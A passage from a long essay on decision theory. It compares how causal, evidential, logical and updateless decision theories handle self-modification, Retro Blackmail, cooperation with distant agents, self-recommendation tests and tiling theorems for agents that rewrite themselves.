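A more intelligent agent would estimate *p* more accurately and might find cheaper ways to avoid the patch, but neither would give it a reason to install the patch. Later reflection wouldn't either. If offered the patch again ten years on, Son-of-CDT would still use the causal counterfactuals of its first rewrite, so the table would come out the same. It can study the arguments for LDT, agree that LDT agents keep their money, and correctly predict that it will lose $100 million itself. It will conclude that it had an unlucky origin, which no rewrite can now change. Agents repair bugs that leave them worse off by their own standards, but Son-of-CDT judges that the repair itself would leave it worse off.

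In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), Nesov suggests that a CDT agent behaves as if it were gradually ceasing to care about more and more of the world, because it ignores whatever it can no longer affect. Becoming Son-of-CDT stops this process but doesn't restore what the agent has already lost. The comparison is a little strained for Retro Blackmail, since the agent still cares about the $100 million. It fits better where the agent loses the help of others whom it could never affect.

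### Cooperation with agents out of reach

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) begins with a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each can either give every other player $2 or take $5, and they can't communicate. If everyone gives, each ends up with $38, and if everyone takes, each gets $5. Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should give, and called this *superrationality*.

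A CDT agent would commit to giving if the other players were going to be copied from it later. But if they already exist and merely think as it does, its commitment won't cause them to give, so both the agent and any successor it writes will take the $5.

Oesterheld applies the idea to agents so far apart that they can never interact. For example, one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. It can reduce suffering by one more unit, or use the same resources to create a society full of art and science, which would be worth 100 units to agents elsewhere with other values. Far away, an agent that cares about art lives among plenty of art and a great deal of suffering, and faces the reverse choice. If the two reason alike, each can expect to do much better by helping the other's values than by serving its own. LDT and EDT agents take this into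 account. Son-of-CDT takes the one unit, because the distant agent's reasoning does not depend on the rewrite.

Oesterheld gives a simple formula for the size of the loss. Suppose *n* agents always choose alike, and each can either produce *b* units for its own values or *B* units for each of *k* others picked at random. If all of them help, any one agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from each of the *n* choices, so it can expect

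*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *B* = *kB*.

Helping is better whenever *kB* is greater than *b*. With one beneficiary each and the figures above, Son-of-CDT gets 1 unit where it could have had 100.

Agents in the past raise the same issue. An earlier civilisation might have decided whether to preserve something its successors would value, using the same reasoning that would lead those successors to look after what it valued. Son-of-CDT would give that civilisation nothing in return, because the civilisation made its decision before the agent rewrote itself.

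The loss is large only if there are many agents beyond the agent's causal reach. Oesterheld thinks this is likely because the universe may well be infinite. The agent must also care about what happens in those distant places, so a trading program that cares only about its bank balance loses nothing. The distant agents must care about what happens in the agent's region, and the agent must be able to guess what they want and provide it without giving up much.

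The others' reasoning must also be correlated with the agent's, but the correlation can be weak. If the agent's decision to help raises the probability that each of a billion others helps by one percentage point, it can expect ten million more helpers. But even a weak correlation with beings nobody has observed is very hard to establish, and experiments can't settle how much weight a decision should give it. If an agent helped and later learned that the others had helped too, a defender of CDT would say they would have helped anyway.

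On Earth, Oesterheld expects the loss to be small. There are far fewer agents, and most deal with each other repeatedly, so they have ordinary causal reasons to cooperate. People also don't seem to reason superrationally very often. When Hofstadter tried a version of his game on twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected.

A CDT agent could recover part of the loss if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. Near-copies of the agent would then keep branching off after the rewrite, so it would have a causal reason to make them cooperate. However, close copies mostly share its values, so they would have less to gain from trading.

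### Would an early rewrite be enough?

If predictors scan the running system, an agent that rewrites itself soon after it starts running will have few earlier predictions to worry about, since most predictors will arrive after the rewrite.

An early rewrite doesn't help the agent in Retro Blackmail, because the researcher uses code from before the agent first ran. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the agent would decline to rewrite itself even if it had the chance before the researcher obtained that code. How much this matters in practice depends on who holds the original code. An early rewrite doesn't help with distant agents either, since their reasoning never depended on the agent.

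If the agent can get the researcher to look at its new code before the researcher decides whether to blackmail it, installing the patch would causally help prevent the blackmail. CDT would then recommend installing the patch and showing it to the researcher. A blackmailer who understood this would avoid looking. The threat therefore works best for someone who can stay out of contact until the virus is released, so the case is still possible, but in fewer situations.

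The blackmailer doesn't have to be a perfect predictor either. The blackmailer would gain $100 million if the agent paid and lose $150 million if the agent refused, so a risk-neutral blackmailer would go ahead if the chance of payment was above 60%.

### Is paying simply correct?

A defender of CDT can accept all these figures and deny that the agent has made a mistake. Carlsmith illustrates the argument in Newcomb's problem with a friend who can see inside the closed box and will advise taking both boxes whatever it contains. Likewise, a friend who knew what the blackmailer would do would never advise installing the patch. If the virus is coming, the patch costs $50 million, and if it isn't, the patch makes no difference. On this view, LDT agents do better only because the blackmailer leaves them alone.

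When the agent declines the patch, the blackmailer has not yet decided anything, and only the original code is in the past. Defenders therefore need a stronger claim than the one they often make, that the past is fixed. They have to treat the blackmailer's future decision as fixed because the agent cannot *cause* it to be different, even though it would be different if the agent's algorithm gave another answer.

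Carlsmith thinks this way of reasoning fails even in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, where each can send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself. If a CDT agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will send, it values sending at $10,000 and taking at $11,000, so it takes. Carlsmith objects that the agent should not expect $10,000 if it sends, because the other program would then have to send too and the agent would get $1 million.

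The defender can answer that $10,000 measures what sending would *cause*, and that no other figure is relevant to a choice. This is the central disagreement. Carlsmith finds the case against CDT compelling for identical programs, but admits to having no especially deep reply to the defence of two-boxing.

Even if the defender is right about the agent, a designer has little reason to leave CDT in place. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT recommends paying a blackmailer but recommends building agents that refuse. The designer writes the original code before anyone makes predictions from it, so what the designer writes causally affects all of those predictions. A designer who follows CDT and expects Retro Blackmail should therefore build an agent that accepts the patch.

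### What if the agent might be a simulation?

A CDT agent can also reach the LDT answer if it can't tell whether it is the real agent or a simulation. Suppose the researcher makes the prediction by running the original code in enough detail to create this uncertainty, and the agent cares only about the real agent's money. If it is the simulation, installing the patch prevents the blackmail and saves the real agent at least $100 million. If it is real, installing the patch costs at most $50 million. At even odds, the patch saves at least $25 million on average, so CDT recommends installing it.

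This depends on what the agent cares about. Carlsmith considers an agent in Newcomb's problem that cares only about itself, whether it is the real agent or the simulation, and that gets nothing if it is the simulation. Its choice then matters to it only if it is real, and in that case CDT says to take both boxes. This objection doesn't apply to an AI system that wants some result in the outside world, because its simulated and real versions want the same thing.

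In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far the idea extends. "Anthropics" here means reasoning about which of several observers one is. The "ex ante optimal policy" is the best policy to commit to in advance, which they judge evidentially, by the expected utility of the whole situation given that the agent follows the policy.

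Their method is easiest to see with a predictor who is right 75% of the time. Such a predictor might toss a coin, simulate the agent on tails, and fill the closed box at random on heads. On average there is one real agent and half a simulated one, so an agent that divides its credence in proportion to those numbers assigns a probability of one third to being simulated. One-boxing then has an expected causal benefit of about $333,000, minus about $700 for the chance that the agent is real and gives up the $1,000.

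Cooper and colleagues generalise this to any number of *dependants*, which are parts of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. They don't have to contain simulations. The agent gives some credence to being each dependant, with more weight on those that respond more strongly to small changes in its policy. If the dependence is smooth enough to have a derivative, Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT, combined with these beliefs, permits a policy π exactly when, for every act *a*,

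∂E[ U | π ] / ∂π(*a*) ≤ 0.

This means shifting a little probability towards any one act would not raise the policy's expected utility as judged in advance. The policy judged best in advance always passes this test, since no change can improve it.

But CDT can permit other policies too. In one of their examples, twins named Dorothea and Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. She tends to imitate Dorothea, but not reliably. In one version, CDT permits Dorothea to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy and gives her an expected utility of about 2.19. It also permits her always to defect, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available and gives her about 1.68. CDT permits the worst policy because the slope of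 expected utility is zero at the bottom of the curve as well as at the top. The theorem therefore shows only that a CDT agent may follow the best advance policy.

The result also assumes that dependants who act more than once randomise afresh each time, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary. They must also rule out sudden jumps in how a dependant responds, such as a predictor filling the box for an agent certain to one-box but not for one that is 99.9% likely to. They prove that, if jumps are allowed, there is a problem in which no reasonable beliefs of this kind make CDT permit the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring, and thinks that its act makes a copy's matching act more likely.

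A further limit concerns predictions based on facts about the agent's birth. If Omega predicts from the agent's DNA and the agent has no doubts about who it is, CDT favours a plan to one-box only if the agent evaluates the plan from before its birth, as if it could choose its own genes. The theorems don't specify how a prediction is made, so they can cover this case, but the agent would have to give some credence to *being* the prediction, even though nobody has simulated the agent. That is much harder to accept than the idea that it might be a running copy of its original code.

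Cooperation with distant agents requires a similar belief. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who wear different-coloured shoes. CDT may not permit the best advance policy if each twin is sure which one it is, so Cooper and colleagues let an agent give credence to being someone whose observations differ from its own. Carlsmith describes twins who wear different-coloured hats, and thinks they should cooperate even though each knows which one it is. The agent that cares about suffering can see that it is not the one surrounded by art, and CDT gives it no reason to help unless it is willing to doubt this.

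## Does wanting to replace itself show that a theory is wrong?

A CDT agent would pay to become a one-boxer before an 8:00 scan, and an EDT agent that fears blackmail would pay to become a refuser. Each can see in advance that it would do better with a different theory. Some philosophers conclude that such theories can't be correct accounts of rational choice. Others reply that it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational, so a theory could be true even if people would do better not to follow it.

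### When does a theory recommend itself?

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is a decision, so an agent can use a decision theory to make it. Skyrms called a sequence of decision problems a "world". A theory is self-recommending for a world if an agent who uses it to pick a method for the problems in that world would pick that theory. A theory might recommend itself for some worlds and a conflicting theory for others.

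Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes the criterion more precise. A "comprehensive strategy" assigns an available act to every decision problem. A decision problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, utilities and options. A theory is self-recommending, relative to a given set of probabilities and utilities, if the strategies its followers might carry out are among those it ranks best.

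Meacham doesn't expect agents to prefer a good theory to every alternative in every situation. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads but expects to forget this before it can bet. It would rather follow the rule "always bet on heads" than its usual theory, but this is a problem with its memory, not with the theory. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update in the standard way, keep the same utilities and continue to follow the theory.

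When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) usually end up much poorer than people who always take one box, so EDT ranks the one-boxing strategy above its own.

CDT fails in a case with no predictor, called Satan's Apple, which Meacham takes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss worth 10 to her. One more piece can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so CDT recommends accepting every offer, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. The rule "take the first hundred pieces and then stop" would have left her with almost 1, so CDT itself ranks following that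 rule above accepting every offer.

CDT fails more simply in the 8:00 scan, if the agent chooses its theory before the scan and the scan can detect the choice. But CDT passes in Retro Blackmail, where the agent prefers to stay as it is and loses $100 million. So a theory can recommend itself even in a case where its followers do very badly.

### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. A theory is self-undermining if it doesn't count itself among the permissible choices when an agent asks which theory to use, and self-recommending if it does. Suppose a self-undermining theory were correct. It would then permit exactly the rational acts, so its verdict that using it is irrational would be right. But it can't be irrational to use a theory that always gives the right verdicts, which is a contradiction. A correct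 theory might be too hard for anyone to compute, but Pettigrew sets this aside by assuming that anyone who uses a theory manages to pick an option it permits.

To apply the test, Pettigrew imagines an agent that knows it will face a decision problem but doesn't know which one. Ordinary expected utility theory passes. In each problem *D*, it picks an option with the highest expected utility, so no rival theory *T* can do better on average, whatever probabilities μ the agent gives to the possible problems:

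average over μ of E[ utility of expected utility theory's choice in *D* ] ≥ average over μ of E[ utility of *T*'s choice in *D* ]

Decision theories that allow for attitudes to risk often recommend replacing themselves. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a cautious agent might square the probability of getting the better of two outcomes. It then values a coin toss for 3 units or nothing at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it prefers 1 unit for certain. Pettigrew considers such an agent, which gives one of two states a probability of 30% and thinks all problems with two options and those two states are equally likely. It would rather be less cautious and raise the probability to a power between about 1.2 and 2 instead of squaring it.

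Pettigrew also found that nearly all the rules for agents with imprecise probabilities, such as "between 30% and 60%", undermine themselves. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) reach a milder conclusion, that the popular rules never straightforwardly undermine themselves but often forbid some ways of choosing between the options they leave open, such as picking at random.

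This does not settle whether CDT or EDT passes. The proof for expected utility theory assumes that the state of the world is independent of what the agent chooses, and Newcomb's problem puts that assumption in doubt. Pettigrew leaves the causal and evidential versions for future work.

Passing the test does little to show that a theory is right, either. A theory that permits every option passes, as Pettigrew notes. Maximin, the rule of picking the option with the best worst case, also passes if the agent might face a problem in which every option could leave it with nothing. All theories then have the same worst case, so maximin ranks none above itself. Son-of-CDT passes too, since it keeps its seven o'clock cutoff whenever it gets the chance to move it, but it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality included a cutoff at that particular time.

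### Can it be rational to become irrational?

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), calls a theory *self-effacing* if it tells people to believe some other theory. He thinks a theory could do this and still be true. In one of his examples, which he credits to the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational.

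A defender of CDT can say the same about one-boxing. Becoming a one-boxer before a scan is like taking the drug, and leaving the $1,000 behind later is like acting under its influence. CDT would then be the true theory of which acts are rational, though not always the best theory to have.

Carlsmith, who rejects CDT for other reasons, accepts part of this. If Omega paid millions to anyone who believed that Paris is in Ohio, it might be worth acquiring that belief, but the belief would still be false. Carlsmith concludes that anyone who argues from self-modification has to specify which incentives count. They might consider only changes that pay off in a wide range of situations, or only problems that are in some sense fair.

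This challenges Pettigrew's claim that it can't be irrational to use a correct theory. The claim is hard to deny in Pettigrew's model, where the value of using a theory is just the value of the options it picks. But a predictor can also reward or punish an agent for its theory before the agent picks anything. Using the correct theory could then leave an agent worse off even though every act the theory recommends is right.

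Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. Upsilon, who pays only agents that choose by alphabetical order, is unfair because the payout depends on the agent's reasons.

They also deny that one-boxing is irrational in the same way as refusing to smoke in the *smoking lesion* problem, a comparison CDT's defenders often make. In that problem, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Refusing to smoke is a mistake because it gives up a pleasure without preventing cancer. But a CDT agent would eagerly bind itself to one-box before the prediction, and would reject an offer to bind itself not to smoke. So by CDT's own standard, the two cases differ in a way that matters to what one should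 want to do. A defender of CDT can accept this difference but say it matters only to the earlier decision about whether to bind oneself.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that a predictor could just as well give the million to agents disposed to take both boxes, a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. If the reward depended on what the agent did in Newcomb's Revenge itself, an LDT agent would take both boxes and collect it. If it depended on what the agent would do in the original problem, no policy could win the million from both predictors, and the best policy would depend on which predictor the agent was more likely to meet. The objection shows that getting rich in one problem isn't enough to make a theory correct, though it doesn't show that one-boxing is wrong in Newcomb's problem.

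### Is the problem just a lack of willpower or contracts?

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend standard decision theory in another way, by arguing that Eve loses her place in Eden because she can't bind herself, not because she reasons badly. Meacham states their idea as the *Binding Principle*: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory.

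If the principle is right, EDT and CDT both pass Meacham's test. An EDT agent would bind itself to one-box before it saw into the boxes, and Eve would bind herself to accept only finitely many pieces. But Meacham rejects the principle. An agent that can bind itself has extra options, so it faces a different problem, and doing well there doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. An agent would also do better if it were omniscient, but we don't ignore a theory's bad advice to agents that aren't.

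This is not a good excuse, because Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* does better without binding. It requires the agent to perform the act that belongs to the best comprehensive strategy, as judged by the agent's initial probabilities. In effect, the agent does what it would have bound itself to do, which makes the theory a close relative of UDT. Eve may then stop after a hundred pieces without being bound.

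Meacham thinks cohesive decision theory recommends itself, but is cautious because the test was designed for theories that use only current probabilities. The theory also gives some odd advice. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory tells her to go, even though she will probably drink.

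### Plans, commitments and self-recommendation

Three properties are easy to confuse. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it never makes a plan and then abandons it. It has *no use for commitments* if it could not gain by binding its later choices. Its theory is *self-recommending* if an agent using the theory to choose a decision theory may choose that same one.

Suppose that, in the counterfactual mugging, the agent hears about Omega's offer before Omega makes its prediction or tosses the coin, so it has time to plan. A *naive* agent adopts the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will follow through. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and considers only plans it would follow, so it can end up with a different plan from the naive agent's. A *resolute* agent adopts the best plan and sticks to it because it is the plan. Edward McClennen defended resolute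 choice in 1990, and David Gauthier has defended a similar view.

| | Plan before the toss | Act on heads | Expected value | Keeps its plan? | Would gain from a binding contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Refuses | $0 | No | Yes |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | Refuses | $0 | Yes | Yes |
| Resolute | Pay | Pays | $45 | Yes | No |

The naive agent plans to pay but changes its mind when it sees heads. Omega foresees this, so the agent would get nothing on tails either. The sophisticated agent knows that it would refuse on heads and never plans otherwise, so it is dynamically consistent. Its own refusal would not surprise it, but it would still pay up to $45 for a contract that forced it to hand over the $10 on heads.

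The resolute agent gets the $45 without a contract, but it has to give up *separability*, the principle that an agent should judge the rest of a plan only by what can still happen. Once the coin has landed heads, the only reason to pay is the tails outcome, which can no longer happen. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) accepts this loss and offers procedures for finding a resolute plan, which it treats as a compromise between the agent's successive selves.

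Resolute choice differs slightly from updateless choice. If the agent first hears of Omega's offer after the coin has landed heads, it has no earlier plan to keep, so a view that bases resoluteness on actual plans gives it no reason to pay. Cohesive decision theory and UDT don't need an earlier plan, because they base the choice on what the agent would have chosen in advance.

An agent can also have trouble carrying out a plan when it learns nothing new along the way. Schwarz considers short sequences of choices with no relevant new information between them, where some forms of CDT can make a plan rational to choose as a whole but not to carry out step by step. The online essay *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* treats the relation between choices before and after new information as a separate question from how to score a gamble, but stresses that some combinations of answers are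 impossible.

Sophisticated choice does not recommend itself in the mugging. Before the toss, a sophisticated agent that could choose how to plan would value resoluteness at $45 and its present method at nothing. But a theory can recommend itself even if an agent following it would sometimes gain from a commitment. Suppose a maximin agent chooses first between 1 unit for certain and a bet that pays 3 if it rains, then between 1 unit for certain and a bet that pays 3 if it doesn't. If it considers each choice separately, it takes the certain unit both times and gets 2. The two bets together would have guaranteed it 3, so it would gain by binding itself to take both. Yet maximin still recommends itself to an agent that might face any problem at all, for the trivial reason given earlier.

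An agent may also need commitments for reasons unrelated to its decision theory. The forgetful bettor wants to bind itself because its memory is poor, and a perfectly resolute borrower may have to sign a contract because the lender can't see how resolute it is.

### Is there a neutral way to compare theories?

A natural way to compare decision theories is to see whose followers do best. This test favours EDT over CDT in Newcomb's problem, but it favours CDT in a series of ten baseball games that Arntzenius describes. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet.

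A CDT agent ignores the prediction because it has no effect on the game, and always bets on the Yankees. It can expect to gain 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 per game. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because if it hears it will win, it would rather win $2 than $1, and if it hears it will lose, it would rather lose $1 than $2. It can expect to lose $0.70 per game.

Comparing the theories overall requires weighing the baseball games against Newcomb's problem. Pettigrew points out that this kind of weighing is what a decision theory is for. An outside standard would beg the question against any theory that weighs cases differently, which is one of Pettigrew's reasons for testing each theory by its own standard.

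Even within a single problem, the theories measure success differently. Suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time scanned the agent at 6:00, and the agent chooses its theory at 7:00. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. EDT and LDT both treat the difference as the value of choosing a one-boxing theory. Under CDT, these averages are the wrong measure because they compare agents whose boxes already had different contents at 7:00. With the contents held fixed, a two-boxing theory earns $1,000 more.

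In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) tries to supply a common measure for comparing decision theories by asking which one would give the highest average utility if a policymaker could set everyone's theory, perhaps through education. The model treats an agent's decision theory as a possible cause of the prediction. A predictor who knows only the agent's age and schooling won't notice if the policymaker changes the agent's theory, but one who watches eye movements or brain activity might.

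Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. Under theory *d*, the average payoff is

*x* × P(takes both boxes under *d*) + *z* × P(predictor expects one-boxing under *d*).

Sjölander assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to one-box, while CDT agents take both boxes. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when the policymaker switches everyone from EDT to CDT. The switch gains *x* and loses *z*Δ, so CDT does better only if

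Δ < *x*/*z*.

With the usual prizes, *x*/*z* is 0.001. If the switch makes a two-boxing prediction ten percentage points more likely, it costs each agent $100,000 on average and gains them only $1,000. But if the predictor relies on schooling alone, Δ is zero and CDT earns more, however accurate the predictor was before the policymaker intervened.

This makes clear what the comparison depends on, but the measure isn't neutral, because it is based on the causal effects of intervening to change the agents' theory. A defender of EDT could instead compare how well the agents who actually follow each theory do. Sjölander also proves that CDT always does at least as well as EDT if agents have correct beliefs and their theory affects their utility only through their acts. This result is less surprising given that the measure and CDT both rank options by the effects of intervening. The theorem doesn't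 cover Newcomb's problem when the agent's theory affects the prediction.

The result also depends on when the policymaker intervenes. CDT wins if the intervention comes after the predictor's scan, but a one-boxing theory can win if it comes before. The date of the intervention is therefore a cutoff, like the date of self-modification for son-of-CDT.

### An error or a correct standard?

If Pettigrew's argument is sound and CDT fails the test, CDT was never the correct theory. A CDT agent that rewrites itself corrects only the mistakes it can recognise by causal reasoning. Son-of-CDT still recommends taking both boxes after a 6:00 scan, so the rest of the error remains. It also recommends itself, so an agent that follows it can't discover the error by asking whether it would rather follow another theory.

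If CDT is instead true but self-effacing, taking both boxes after the early scan is rational, and Son-of-CDT keeps a correct standard. Its irrational acts are the ones that earn it more money, such as leaving $1,000 behind after an 8:00 scan. Replacing Son-of-CDT with an LDT agent would then mean giving up a sound judgement about early predictions for a more profitable disposition. Someone might still have good reason to do this if they expected to meet a blackmailer who held the original code.

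## What does an updateless agent hold fixed?

CDT and EDT agents want to rewrite themselves because they expect to make later choices that they would now like to rule out. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) already makes the choices it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it should have nothing to gain from a rewrite. Demski and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a UDT agent never prefers to change how it decides, and therefore has no wish to change its prior, even a bad one.

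### The two formulas

UDT 1.0 is the name for Dai's first, act-by-act version of the theory. On observing *o*, the agent does

argmax over acts *a* of E[ U | the agent's response to *o* is *a* ]

Here "argmax" means whichever option makes the number highest, and E is an average taken with the agent's prior. UDT 1.1 is Dai's corrected version, the familiar rule for whole policies:

argmax over policies π of E[ U | the agent's policy is π ]

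The first formula differs only slightly from EDT's. An EDT agent would add "and the agent has observed *o*" after the bar. In the counterfactual mugging, that addition removes the tails outcome and lowers the value of paying from $45 to −$10.

UDT 1.1 avoids the coordination failures of UDT 1.0, but it needs far more computation. A UDT 1.1 agent with two possible responses to each of 20 observations has about a million policies (2^20) to compare, while a UDT 1.0 agent compares two acts each time it makes an observation.

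### Why UDT 1.1 never prefers to modify itself

In Demski and colleagues' model, each self-modifying act has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but does not force the agent's later responses. For example, a robot could pretend to alter its own circuits with a soldering iron instead of actually altering them.

Any policy π then has an *effective policy*, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. It replaces each self-modifying act with its double and includes the forced responses directly. For example, if π is "on Monday, solder in a circuit that makes me take one box on Wednesday", then eff(π) is "on Monday, pretend to solder, and on Wednesday, take one box".

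The theorem needs one assumption, *policy fairness*, which is that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

1. Take any policy π that includes self-modification.
2. Its effective policy eff(π) includes none, so there is nothing left to replace, and eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy. By policy fairness, they have the same expected utility.
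4. Every self-modifying policy is therefore matched by one that does not self-modify, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to self-modify.

The word "strictly" matters, because the agent may be indifferent. It could still carry out a free rewrite that left its behaviour the same.

A CDT agent can also see on Monday that pretending to solder and then taking one box would earn as much as real soldering. But pretending won't work, because the agent will recalculate on Wednesday and take both boxes. A UDT agent makes the same calculation on both days, so it can rely on itself to take one box on Wednesday without soldering anything.

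Policy fairness rules out characters such as Upsilon and Omicron, who respond to how an agent thinks. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since an environment could punish agents for leaving themselves unmodified. But it also rules out ordinary reasons for a rewrite. If new code would produce the same acts with half the electricity, rewriting and not rewriting would have the same effective behaviour but different utilities, which policy fairness forbids. The model also assumes that every self-modification works with certainty. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that a real program won't rewrite itself in order to behave differently, but not that it will leave its code alone.

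### What the theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because UDT 1.1 settles everything in one calculation, so the agent doesn't have to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued in 2013 that a useful tiling result should allow for such a later self, and called this requirement the *Vingean principle*. An agent should be able to trust its later self as people trust a strong chess player to choose good moves without knowing which moves they will be.

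UDT 1.0 is a better fit, since it chooses each act while uncertain about the others, but it can have good reason to rewrite itself. In the game with the red and green buttons, let *r* be the agent's probability that it presses red on the other try. Pressing red is worth $5 × *r* and pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − *r*), so red looks better when *r* is above two thirds. The agent would then gain by modifying itself to press green both times.

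The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out such cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each act in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own act. This assumption fails in the button game, where two greens beat two reds but green looks worse at each press. Given the assumption and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent trusts its decisions only because the theorem assumes that it thinks they are good.

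Their main theorem replaces it with assumptions that make the agent reason about its own decision procedure.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modifying act changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | A self-modifying act is worth the same as its harmless double would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway |
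| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "whichever second act belongs to the best pair" as from the best pair it could name |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the act that looks best for the other observation on its own also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which acts this will produce |

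Suppose that on observing *o* the agent could do a self-modifying act *m*, which would force it to do *b* on observing something else, *o*′. The proof shows that *m* is worth no more than the best ordinary act:

1. By fine-grained fairness, *m* is worth as much as its harmless double combined with doing *b* on *o*′.
2. That combination is worth no more than the best pair of acts for *o* and *o*′, where the act for *o* is an ordinary one.
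3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least as much if it names only its act for *o* and describes the other as "whichever act belongs to the best pair".
4. By action coordination, the act it has described is the one UDT 1.0 will choose on *o*′. The agent already knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so the description tells it nothing new and can be dropped.
5. What remains is the value of the best ordinary act on *o*.

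The agent never has to work out what it will do on *o*′, which is the kind of trust that the Vingean principle requires.

Demski and colleagues think two of the assumptions are too strong. They call the limits on self-modification severe, though they expect a better theorem could relax them considerably. A realistic agent would edit source code that governs many responses at once. Faith in joint argmax is also demanding, because the agent must estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities. There is a consistent way to do this, but no computer could carry it out. The last two difficulties concern agents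 with limited time to think, which the theorem doesn't model.

Much of the earlier work on tiling concerned agents that act only if they can prove that an act is safe. Such an agent would like a successor that follows the same rule, so it needs to know that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle because it implies that a consistent proof system of the usual kind cannot prove, in general, that everything it proves is true. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that an agent can avoid this obstacle in simple cases by proving that a safety proof will exist later, without proving safety directly. Demski and colleagues avoid it by using probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

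Demski has since worked with Anson Berns on when one reasoner that learns over time can justifiably trust another. But *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) acknowledges that their model leaves out updatelessness and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The model therefore does not strengthen the results for UDT.

### What this stability preserves

A UDT agent that never modifies itself still responds to evidence, but it uses its prior to decide, once, what it will do after each possible observation. The prior plays the same role as the 7:00 cutoff does for Son-of-CDT.

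Suppose someone offers to replace the agent's prior with a more accurate one. The agent evaluates the offer using its current prior, and it has already picked the policy that this prior ranks highest. If the replacement would leave its behaviour unchanged, the agent gains nothing, and any change in behaviour would be, by its current prior, at best equally good and usually worse. The agent might even pay to prevent the replacement. It can treat the offer as evidence, perhaps because the person making it seems well informed, but the old prior also determines how much that evidence counts.

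In many situations none of this makes a practical difference. Let φ be the claim that the agent responds to a certain observation in a certain way. Demski and colleagues split the expected utility of φ into one term for each observation *o* the agent might make:

E[ U | φ ] = sum over *o* of P( *o* | φ ) × E[ U | φ and *o* ]

An agent's response to an observation changes only one term in the sum if it doesn't affect how likely each observation is or how well things go after any other observation. The best response is then the one an updating agent would choose. For example, a UDT agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella looks at the sky and decides as an updating agent would. It acts differently only if its prior implies that what it does after one observation affects what happens after another.

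### A coin of unknown bias

For example, in a variation on the counterfactual mugging, Omega uses a biased coin, and the agent's prior treats every bias from 0% to 100% heads as equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega tosses the coin several times in front of the agent. As before, Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails.

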